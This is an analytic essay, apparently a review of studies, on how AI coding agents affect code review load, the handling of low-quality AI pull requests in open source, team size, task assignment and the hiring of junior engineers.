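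His description could also support the opposite conclusion. He says that someone with no knowledge of the codebase could have pointed out what was wrong with the old kind of pull request, so it was easy to reject. A reviewer might need five minutes to see that a program doesn't run, but an hour to see that a tidy change that runs charges tax twice on refunds. Fewer people can catch the second problem, because they need to know the refund code. If agents also let weak engineers submit more changes, their colleagues could lose more time than before.

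### When cheaper reviews cost more in total

If an engineer submits $n$ changes a week and each takes colleagues $c$ hours to review and later repair, colleagues spend $nc$ hours on that week's changes. If AI multiplies the number of changes by $k$ and the hours per change by $m$, it multiplies the total by $km$. Tripling the changes while halving the hours per change gives $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, so colleagues spend 50% more time. With three times as many changes, the hours per change must fall by two thirds to keep the total the same.

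An engineer whose work takes more of colleagues' time doesn't always do more harm, because the engineer's net contribution also includes the value of the work. In these invented figures, a working change is worth 3 hours and one of the old kind is worth 2.

| | Changes a week | Value of each | Cost of each | Total cost | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | −8 |
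| AI halves the cost of each change | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| AI halves the cost and triples the changes | 12 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| AI triples the changes at the old cost | 12 | 3 | 4 | 48 | −12 |

If AI halves the time colleagues spend on each change and triples the number of changes, colleagues spend 8 more hours a week in total, but the engineer goes from a net loss of 8 hours a week for the team to a net gain of 12. If the time spent on each change stays the same, the total loss grows even though the loss per change falls from 2 hours to 1, because there are three times as many changes. Additional changes increase the team's loss unless each one is worth more than the time colleagues spend on it.

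All this assumes that colleagues have time for 24 hours of review and repair, which is three working days for one person. If they don't, the changes wait in a queue or go through with less checking.

### More code, but little more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether companies have run into this limit. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering teams, covering about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some than at others. The paper compares early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

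After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the issues that teams resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. Teams resolve an issue once its code is in use. The number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues didn't seem to be getting bigger, judging by a model that predicts how long each would take an engineer.

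Meanwhile, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become a bottleneck. Even if the number of completed issues rose by the full 12%, each issue would have taken about 10% more pull requests than before. If each pull request also took, say, 10% more effort to review, total review effort would have risen by 35%.

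The data show no measurable effect on employment. For agents, they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment and of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers, so a 10% cut in engineering jobs could have gone undetected.

These are averages for whole firms, so they don't show whose changes needed the revisions. Weak engineers could account for most of the extra review, or strong engineers could be submitting bigger and more ambitious changes.

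### Why extra code runs out of effect

Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual developers on GitHub. The gains shrank at nearly every stage between writing code and releasing it.

| Increase 21–30 weeks after adoption | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
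| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. The most important parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code adds nothing without extra human effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. The higher the elasticity, the more a team can make up for scarce reviewers with plentiful code. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

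Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ while the human effort at the next stage stays fixed. With their estimates, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$G = \left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in what arrives from the earlier stage initially raises the next stage's output by 0.75%. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, $(0.25 - 1)/0.25 = -3$. If the amount of code doubles, $G = (0.094 + 0.25)^{-1/3} \approx 1.43$, so the next stage produces 43% more. If the amount of code grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the next stage produces only 59% more. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the code would give 68% more, and the gain would have no upper limit.

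There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, so the losses compound. Doubling the code raises releases by about 8%, and unlimited code raises them by about 9%.

Demirer and colleagues fitted these numbers to autocomplete data alone and call the model highly stylized. If interactive agents only wrote code, the model would predict about 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases. The actual increases were 65% and 20%, so agents evidently speed up some of the later work too, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a team with a monthly schedule publishes twelve releases a year however much each one contains. The model also can't separate review from the other human work at each stage, so Chen and Stratton's direct measurements are better evidence that review is the problem.

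### Who does the extra reviewing

In open source, a project's most active contributors usually do the reviewing. Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied what happened to them after Copilot arrived in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). An earlier version was titled *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*.

Copilot's limited preview began in June 2021 and supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who worked in those languages with contributors who worked in others, such as Java and C++. They couldn't see who used Copilot. Among the quarter of contributors who had made the most commits beforehand, commits fell by 19% and reviews rose by 6.5%. In the least active quarter, commits rose by 43.5%. Pull requests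 in the supported languages needed 2.4% more follow-up commits before they met the projects' standards.

This looks like a transfer of work from newcomers to experts, but the evidence for it is thinner than the new title suggests. In the main analysis, the difference in reviewing between core contributors and everyone else is significant only at the 10% level. (The same analysis gives a 42.9% fall in core contributors' commits relative to other people's, but its coefficient of −0.357 implies 30%.)

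The extra reviewing also seems too small to explain the fall in coding. In Xu and colleagues' illustration, a typical core contributor would review about 10 more pull requests a year and make 164 fewer commits. For reviewing to explain that drop, each extra review would have to take as long as about 16 commits. Some of the pattern could instead be regression to the mean, with unusually busy people slowing down and unusually quiet ones recovering. The equations Xu and colleagues give have no separate term for how core contributors' activity would have changed without Copilot.

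*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the firm had roughly met the target. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

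Reviewers coped by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, but silently approved about twice as many. Some companies have gone further. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid people to review the code.

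At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that engineers later reversed stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring about thinner review, though engineers don't reverse every bad change. But with 3.1 times as many pull requests, engineers had about three times as many reversals to deal with.

Engineers had noticed their work changing before agents became common. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professionals in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Most (82%) said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted modestly toward checking. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the time saved goes into directing, evaluating and correcting the AI.

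### AI-written submissions to open source

Open-source maintainers decide what goes into a project, and they get pull requests from strangers whom nobody interviewed or trained. Open source is therefore a hard test of the idea that AI improves the work of the weakest engineers.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labeled or renamed as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then leveled off. Two projects accounted for about 42% of the pull requests. The true number must be higher, since many maintainers reject such work without calling it slop.

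The reasons maintainers gave partly support Goedecke. They cited a failed build for only 42 pull requests, so most of this code may well have worked line by line. They more often objected that a change made no sense (122), had no value (92) or duplicated another pull request (76). For 117, the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and for 439 they gave none.

Maintainers also dismissed these submissions quickly. They merged fewer than 1%, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours, typically after a single comment. However, the label covers only the cases that maintainers recognized, so it would miss plausible changes with subtle errors, which should worry reviewers most.

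Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked at all pull requests to 294 widely used projects. (The title compares the problem to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests.) In 2025 the projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected from the trend of the previous two years, or about 520 extra a week. Only about 25 of those came from people who contributed to a project just once, and the rest came from repeat contributors. At Kibana, a tool for visualizing data, the weekly average rose from 364 to 545, an increase equal to about a third of the excess across all the projects.

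One-time contributors didn't flood these projects, but the share of their work that maintainers merged was 18% lower than predicted, compared with 3% lower for repeat contributors. The submissions may have become worse, or maintainers may have become quicker to reject strangers whose code looks AI-written. Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so they can't rule out that other changes in 2025 caused the drop.

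Some of the maintainers' accounts closely fit the pessimistic prediction. One described pull requests that "compile but are unreviewable". Others missed being able to tell from a beginner's mistakes what the beginner had misunderstood, which had let them help. AI-written code hides those misunderstandings, so the reviewer has to work out whether the contributor understands the code at all.

Submissions that take little effort to write can overwhelm reviewers, as happened with security reports to cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Maintainers once had to read about six reports to find a real problem. That number rose to 20 or 30, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Even if maintainers could assess each report in half the time, finding a real problem would take 1.7 to 2.5 times as much work as before.

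In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, but only 26% called them a major one.

A bad pull request probably takes more of a reviewer's time at a company than in open source. An open-source maintainer can close a stranger's pull request without explanation and ban the account, while a colleague has to explain what is wrong, read the next version and perhaps repeat the process the following week. On the other hand, companies choose whom they hire, and their reviewers can ask the author to test the change before review.

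### How much AI reviewers help

If AI can write code faster than people can review it, the obvious remedy is to have AI review it too. At the firm in He and colleagues' paper, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the share with a human review.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot to review pull requests with others who hadn't started using it. After Copilot began reviewing, the maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Fast, reliable feedback seems to have encouraged people to submit more, at least at first. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

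Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, an open pull request with a Copilot review was about 4% more likely to merge than one without an AI review. The advantage was smaller for larger changes. Pull requests from automated accounts were about 21% less likely to merge at any given moment, but nearly all those accounts were programs that follow fixed rules, so this result is little evidence about coding agents.

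Whether AI reviewers find the most damaging errors matters more than speed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of an AI-written review. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The paper also describes a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the AI's comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

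Companies often report how many AI review comments their engineers resolve, which can make the tools look better than they are. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a 73.8% resolution rate at the appliance maker Beko and points out that closing a comment isn't the same as fixing the problem. An engineer who doesn't understand a comment can still mark it as resolved, and weak engineers are presumably more likely to do that.

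AI review looks most useful for low-risk work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that a system called RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, with a median review time 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. (It also says the median time to close a change fell by more than 330%, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.) The comparison of review times overstates RADAR's advantage, because people would probably have reviewed low-risk changes quickly too. But if RADAR handles routine changes, reviewers have more time for the changes that could do harm.

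When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people in open source which defenses their projects were likely to adopt, 73% chose stricter automated tests and 48% chose AI reviewers. Tests have the advantage that their results don't depend on another model's judgment. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the author, particularly if both use the same model and lack information about how the rest of the codebase works.

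### Weak engineers before and after AI

No study described here compares the time that colleagues lose to weak engineers before and after those engineers start using AI. The study by He and colleagues found no significant differences in output gains among engineers of different seniority, but its figures on reversals and review are for the whole company. Xu and colleagues grouped contributors by earlier activity, which isn't a measure of skill, and didn't trace the extra reviewing to particular people's code. Goedecke's claim that AI makes weak engineers less harmful is therefore based on experience and reasoning.

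The reasoning is sound for engineers who let the agent do the work. Agents avoid many elementary errors, and little of the rejected open-source work failed to build, which is consistent with that. But Goedecke says that many net-negative engineers distrust AI or are strongly convinced of their own wrong ideas about how to build software, and an agent could help the second group carry out those ideas faster.

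He also describes the quality of a single pull request but leaves out how many there are. If a weak engineer submits 23% more pull requests, the average increase at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, colleagues spend less time in total as long as the time they spend on each falls by at least 19%. That seems achievable if the engineer used to submit code that didn't run. If the number of pull requests doubles, as it did per developer at the firm He and colleagues studied, the time spent on each must fall by half. That is much less likely if the remaining errors are ones only an expert can find.

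## What the evidence implies for team size, roles and hiring

A team rarely produces the sum of what its members would produce alone. Coordination takes some of their time, and one person's mistakes can spoil another's work. Differences between engineers can therefore matter more or less in a team than in a timed test.

### Brooks's arithmetic

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that people and months are not interchangeable. If every member of a team of $n$ has to coordinate with every other, the team has $n(n-1)/2$ channels of communication, which is 3 for a team of three and 45 for a team of ten. New members also need training, which takes time from people who already know the work. He summed this up in what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

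In Brooks's example, three people expect to finish a job in four months, but the first month's work takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months for the team of five. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined. But on these figures alone, the team of five would finish after 4.4 months and the original three after 5. His conclusion holds only if dividing the work up again and testing it more adds about three person-months, and he didn't estimate that extra work.

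The time spent on coordination also affects how many people a team needs once it has AI. Suppose each engineer has 35 hours a week, and each channel takes 2 of those hours from each person it connects. The table shows a team's weekly output, where one unit is the output of an hour of engineering without AI.

| Team size | No agents | Agents double output per hour | Agents also double coordination |
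|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93 | 186 | 162 |
| 5 | 135 | 270 | 190 |
| 9 | 171 | 342 | 54 |

In an invented example, the best team size without agents is nine people, and a tenth would reduce output slightly. Three people with agents produce more than nine without them, because they work faster and spend less time coordinating. If faster coding also doubles the time people spend coordinating, the best size falls to five. Real teams avoid many communication channels by dividing a system into parts that people can work on separately, but the example shows why a modest gain per person could justify a much smaller team.

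Brooks didn't think small teams of excellent people were enough for very large systems. He estimated that OS/360 took 5,000 person-years. A team of ten would have needed ten years to build it, even if each person were seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and less communication multiplied their productivity by seven again.

Fred Brooks favored a proposal by Harlan Mills for a "surgical team", in which a chief programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program while nine others help. The nine include an administrator, an editor for the documentation, a tester, someone who builds tools and an expert on the programming language. They also include a less experienced "copilot", who knows all the code and can take over if something happens to the surgeon. A large project would have many such teams, so only the surgeons would need to agree on the design.

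Coding agents can now do much of the testing, documentation and tool-building in the "surgical team" described in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The team's copilot is harder to replace, because that person has to question the lead programmer's ideas and understand the system well enough to take over the work.

### When one bad step spoils the rest

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. He named the model after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker's skill, $q$, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker's step. With $n$ steps, and leaving out capital, output is proportional to

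$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

If ten steps each preserve 99% of the value, about 90% remains at the end. If one of the ten preserves only 50%, about 46% remains. Shockley multiplied factors in the same way to explain one scientist's output, but here the factors belong to different people, so a weak engineer lowers the value of everyone else's work.

In this model, a company can't make up for low quality at a step by assigning more people to it. Total output is also higher when strong workers are put together. Suppose two engineers have a $q$ of 0.9 and two have 0.6, and each product has two steps. Pairing engineers with the same $q$ gives outputs of 0.81 and 0.36, or 1.17 in total, while two mixed pairs give a total of 1.08.

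Not all software work is O-ring work. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. Work on a payment system that every product depends on is close to an O-ring job, while fixing a list of small, independent display faults is close to a foolproof one. Good automated tests can make work more foolproof by catching some mistakes before they reach anyone else.

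### Does output grow faster than the team?

Brooks would expect each new member to add less than the last. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found the reverse in 164 open-source projects. They counted active developers, $c$, and commits, $R$, in five-day periods, and found that

$$R \propto c^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 4/3.$$

Doubling the number of active developers multiplied commits by about 2.5. The effect was strongest in small projects and faded above 30 or 40 developers.

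They proposed two explanations. The first was that commits prompt other commits, as when someone fixes a bug that a colleague has just introduced. The second was that contributions are heavy-tailed. If the share of people who make more than $r$ commits is proportional to $1/r^{\mu}$, with $\mu$ below 1, a larger group is so much more likely to include an extremely prolific person that the total output of $c$ people grows as $c^{1/\mu}$.

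Under the second explanation, output per person can rise with group size even if no one makes anyone else more productive. In the lognormal distribution that fits the 2008 open-source data, the mean is about 3.7 times the median. A typical person working alone produces the median, but output per person in a large group approaches the mean because the group probably includes a few stars. This pattern therefore doesn't show an employer that adding an average engineer makes the others faster.

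Heavy tails don't account for the whole effect, though. For the Apache web server, Sornette and colleagues estimated a $\mu$ of 0.92, which implies that doubling the group multiplies commits by 2.1, but they measured a factor of 2.8. Timing may explain some of the rest. People count as active only if they commit something, and a busy week before a release raises both the number of active people and the commits each one makes.

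Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 58 larger projects. They counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that commits per member in these projects fell in proportion to team size raised to the power −0.75. At that rate, doubling the team would raise total commits by only 19%. (The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people in larger groups each contribute less.) Maillart and Sornette objected that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work, and that Scholtes and colleagues had studied only large projects.

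The difference in methods mattered more than the choice of projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied both methods to both sets of projects. Sornette's method showed output growing faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while Scholtes's method showed it growing more slowly in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects that Gut and Goldman could trace.

Sornette's method left out periods in which the relationship was not statistically significant, which tended to remove low values of $\beta$. Scholtes's method included each project's first days on GitHub, when one or two people may upload years of earlier work and look enormously productive. Correcting both biases brought the results closer together but didn't reconcile them.

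In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues studied 201 projects, chosen to cover the full range of team sizes, and found that output per person fell as teams grew. Gut and Goldman report that, in the same data, productivity rose slightly with size among teams of fewer than 20 and was lower where people more often edited code that others had written.

*Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2019) found that people on GitHub and Wikipedia tended to do more when they had more collaborators, and that star contributors did not explain the pattern. This suggests that collaborators help each other, but volunteers may also be drawn to projects when activity picks up.

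The evidence supports Brooks's claim for teams of more than a few dozen people, but is inconclusive for smaller ones. It's also weak evidence about companies, where people can't come and go as volunteers do. Gut and Goldman summarize an analysis of company projects that mostly found no clear gain or loss from team size.

### Depending on a few people

Most projects depend on a minority of their members. *We Don't Need Another Hero?* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) examined 661 open-source projects and 171 private company projects. It counted a project as a "hero project" if a fifth of its developers made at least 80% of the commits. About 77% of the open-source projects and 78% of the company projects were hero projects, and the share was higher among larger teams.

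Hero projects resolved issues as quickly as the others, contrary to the expectation that heroes would become bottlenecks. Company projects with heroes even completed a larger share of requested improvements. These results suggest that unequal contributions are normal and that a manager needn't try to even them out. They don't show that heroes cause better results, since a healthy project may attract committed people.

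A project that relies on heroes is at risk if they leave. Researchers measure this risk with the "truck factor", the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck before the project was in trouble. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) cites research showing that most projects do not survive when these people leave and nobody replaces them. *Myth* (2024) describes a study by Calefato and colleagues of 18 projects, in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more.

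*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that people who took over abandoned open source projects were often motivated by their own need for the software. A company can hire a successor instead of waiting for one, but the successor still has to learn the code. If each engineer has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing everyone who understands a system that year is 10% when one engineer understands it and 1% when two do, assuming they leave independently.

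### A few highly paid engineers or more average ones

The ratio of a strong engineer's output to a weaker one's is the number of weaker engineers it would take to replace the strong one, if the work can be divided. The absolute gap in output determines how much more the strong engineer is worth paying. When AI narrows the ratio but widens the absolute gap, a company needs fewer weaker engineers to replace a strong one, but a larger pay difference makes sense as long as a unit of work is worth as much as before.

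A smaller group spends less time on coordination. Suppose a company can hire two engineers at $300,000 each or four at $150,000 each. With the same 35-hour week and 2 hours per engineer for each channel, the pair has 66 hours left for engineering and the group of four has 116. The pair is the better choice if its engineers get at least 1.76 times as much done per hour as the other four, even though each costs twice as much.

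That threshold is below 1.9, the ratio between the typical faster and slower programmer once luck is removed. But the company has to identify the faster programmers first. Nichols couldn't reliably pick out his best students even after each had written ten programs, and an interview gives an employer much less evidence. If the engineers who ask for $300,000 turn out to be only 1.5 times as productive, the four cheaper engineers get more done.

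Hiring fewer, stronger engineers makes more sense when the work is hard. If most engineers can't solve a problem at all, as with Jørgensen's hardest task, hiring more of them won't help. The experiments measured differences in speed and success, but nobody has compared a small team of strong engineers with a larger team of average ones on the same budget, so the choice between them is an inference.

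### Who gets critical work, and who reviews it

Strong engineers should get the work where failure does the most damage, even if they are better at everything. Suppose a failed payment change wastes 100 hours and a failed display change wastes 5. The strong engineer fails 10% of the time and the weak one 40%. The expected loss is 12 hours if the strong engineer makes the payment change and the weak one makes the display change, and 40.5 hours if they swap.

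If critical work goes to strong engineers, "strong" should mean expert in the task, because a distinguished engineer who has never seen the payment code may be a worse choice than a junior who has maintained it for a year. Studies have found that Claude Code users who understood their task succeeded more often, and that people who had done little work on Linux introduced more faults. No study has tested a rule for assigning critical work. Such a rule also creates a risk, since whoever gets the important projects becomes the only person who can do the next one. Assigning a second engineer to assist reduces that risk.

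Kremer also concluded that when work is done in sequence, the best people should do the last steps, because a mistake there destroys a more valuable product. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. His conclusion seems to favor strong reviewers, but reviewers also catch other people's mistakes, which Kremer's workers don't do.

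Mixing strong and weak engineers is better when one person can fix another's mistakes, while grouping engineers of similar ability is best when one person's mistake can spoil everyone's work. As an example of the first case, suppose strong engineers write a correct change 90% of the time and catch 80% of others' mistakes, while weak engineers write a correct change 60% of the time and catch 20%. If each group reviews its own work, 98% of the strong group's changes and 68% of the weak group's end up correct, an average of 83%. If the groups review each other's work, 92% of each group's changes end up correct.

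Mixing strong and weaker engineers on a team puts a lot of reviewing on the strong ones, who could be doing critical work instead. A sensible compromise is to have them review changes that could do serious damage, and to rely on tests, AI reviewers and other colleagues for the rest.

### Review time and the number of changes

If a change takes $w$ hours to write and $r$ hours to review, a team that keeps up with its reviews spends $r/(w+r)$ of its engineering time reviewing. That share rises as people write changes faster.

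| Hours to write | Hours to review | Changes per engineer in a 35-hour week | Share of time on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 23 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 17.5 | 50% |

If a team spent 14% of its time on review before agents, an agent that makes writing three times as fast multiplies its output by only 2.3. If the agent's code also takes twice as long to review, that figure falls to 1.75. If the team still spent only 14% of its time on review, more than half of the new changes would be left waiting, or people would approve them without reading them. At the firm studied by He and colleagues, people mostly approved changes without reading them. A team can work out its own figures from its records, as long as it counts reviewing time honestly.

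Limiting how many unreviewed changes each engineer can have open at once makes more sense than a weekly quota, which would restrict an engineer whose changes take five minutes to check as much as one whose changes take an hour. With a limit on open changes, someone whose work passes review quickly can submit more, while someone whose work needs long discussions has to finish those discussions first. The limit also keeps waiting times down. If 60 changes are open and reviewers finish 30 a week, a new one waits about two weeks.

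Studies have measured longer reviews, heavier loads on reviewers and a growing share of changes that nobody reads. None of the studies described here has tested a limit on the number of open changes. The argument for such a limit is based on arithmetic, and it fails if people respond by combining several changes into one large pull request.

### Judging individuals when output counts are inflated

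Lines of code and commits were poor measures of an engineer's productivity before agents, and they are worse now because agents increase them much more than they increase the number of releases. A manager who rewards lines or commits will mostly reward heavy use of agents.

Even a good measure needs months of data to compare engineers reliably. Flournoy and colleagues found that cycle times varied more from month to month for one developer than between developers. If both distributions are lognormal and the months are independent, their figures imply that lasting differences account for only about 28% of the variation between engineers in a single month. Averaging over a year raises that share to 83%, but the lasting differences may still come from some engineers getting harder tickets.

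Managers should therefore judge engineers over several quarters and look at what happened to their work after it merged. They should consider the hours colleagues spent reviewing, repairing and explaining that work, and the hours the engineer spent helping others. A manager can also ask an engineer to explain a few recent changes, which tests understanding in a way that counting them doesn't. No study described here has tested whether such judgments predict an engineer's later contribution.

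### One-person teams

If agents can fill most of the roles in Brooks's surgical team, perhaps the surgeon can work alone. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one engineer built a digital signature system for people without accounts. The bank had planned the project for four people over six three-week sprints, and the engineer finished it in three sprints.

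The engineer used four AI agents. One turned business requirements into features, another read nine repositories and drafted detailed specifications, a third wrote the core business logic under close supervision, and the last wrote routine code, such as message queues, by itself. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code on first review without structural changes. Testers found one defect before release, an accessibility problem, and nobody found any afterward. Staffing cost R$60,000 instead of the planned R$492,000.

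Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to less waiting. Questions that would have gone to a specialist in another role took minutes to answer instead of days. But coordination outside the team hardly changed, and each story still took 15 to 20 days to deliver because of approvals and handoffs. The engineer also didn't work entirely alone, since other people checked each feature before release and an accessibility specialist had to sign it off.

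The savings are less certain than they look. At the original team's usual rate, five features would have taken four or five sprints rather than six, so the project was 25% to 40% faster than normal, not 50%. It still used only a fifth to a seventh of the labor. The paper also reports a 51% reduction in effort, from 8.93 hours to 2.2 hours per unit of complexity, but that would be a 75% reduction. The 2.2 figure can't be right, because at that rate the project's 890 units would have taken one person 218 hours a week, more than the 168 hours a week contains. The paper seems to mix up hours per unit and units per hour.

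More importantly, the engineer was one of the paper's authors and had more than eight years of experience, including four with the bank's systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues say that this knowledge replaced the checking that teammates would have done. They don't recommend one-person teams as a general model, because everything depends on one person. They suggest, but haven't tested, a team of two engineers who share an understanding of the system, plus part of a product strategist's time. This is close to Brooks's surgeon and copilot.

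Two rewrites in 2026 were much larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, described how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of this rewrite, with a team's support and an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

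Rewriting an existing program is nearly ideal work for agents. The old program defines what the new one should do, and its tests can check much of the result. In the three-factor model, specification and verification are mostly in place before the project starts, so the engineer gets nearly the full benefit of faster execution. A team building a new product has to decide what the product should do and write tests for it, and agents speed up that work less.

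The people were unusual too, since few engineers know a large program as well as its creator does. Success stories also leave out failed attempts, so we can't use them to estimate how often ambitious solo rewrites succeed. These cases show that an expert with agents can do in weeks what once took a team much longer, but a manager can't infer from them what would happen after cutting an average team from four people to one. Across the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents produced no measurable increase in finished work.

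### Hiring beginners

Small teams of experts have few positions for beginners, and employers may already be hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records and found that by July 2025, employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. Across all occupations, employment in that age group had fallen by 13% in those most exposed to AI relative to those least exposed, after controlling for firm-wide changes.

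*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) combined résumés and job postings for about 285,000 US firms. The study counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to implement generative AI in its work. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment did not. The difference came mainly from slower hiring rather than layoffs. The data cover many occupations, so the result isn't specific to software.

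The cause of the decline in junior hiring is in dispute. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. A change in US tax law that year also made software developers more expensive to employ in the short run. All this happened before AI could do much of a junior engineer's job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for shocks that affect everyone at a firm equally, but a firm short of money may cut junior hiring first. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also have been planning to hire fewer juniors for other reasons.

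Studies of broader groups have found little effect. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the US labor market as a whole showed no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 Danish occupations, including software development. A fall in employment among young developers could easily be too small to show up in these averages, so the findings don't contradict the payroll data. Taken together, the evidence suggests that junior hiring in software fell substantially and that AI probably contributed, by an unknown amount. All four studies used data from before the much stronger agents of late 2025 and 2026, which could have changed these effects in either direction.

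An individual employer saves money immediately by hiring fewer beginners. Suppose a company loses $40,000 on a beginner in the first year, including colleagues' time, and gains a net $25,000 a year after that. The company breaks even only if the beginner stays for more than two and a half years. Agents make the first year look worse, because they can do much of the simple work that once offset the cost of training a beginner. But they could also shorten the training by answering questions that colleagues used to answer. If that cuts the first-year loss to $20,000, the company breaks even in less than two years.

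Hiring fewer beginners hurts the profession later. If all employers hired a fifth fewer beginners for five years, and careers last 30 years, the profession would end up only about 3% smaller. But ten years after that, it would be short a fifth of its engineers with 10 to 15 years of experience. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because a competitor can hire the engineers it pays to train. Kremer's model gives another reason to expect too little training. When employers can't observe skill perfectly, they match skilled people imperfectly, so people invest too little in becoming skilled.

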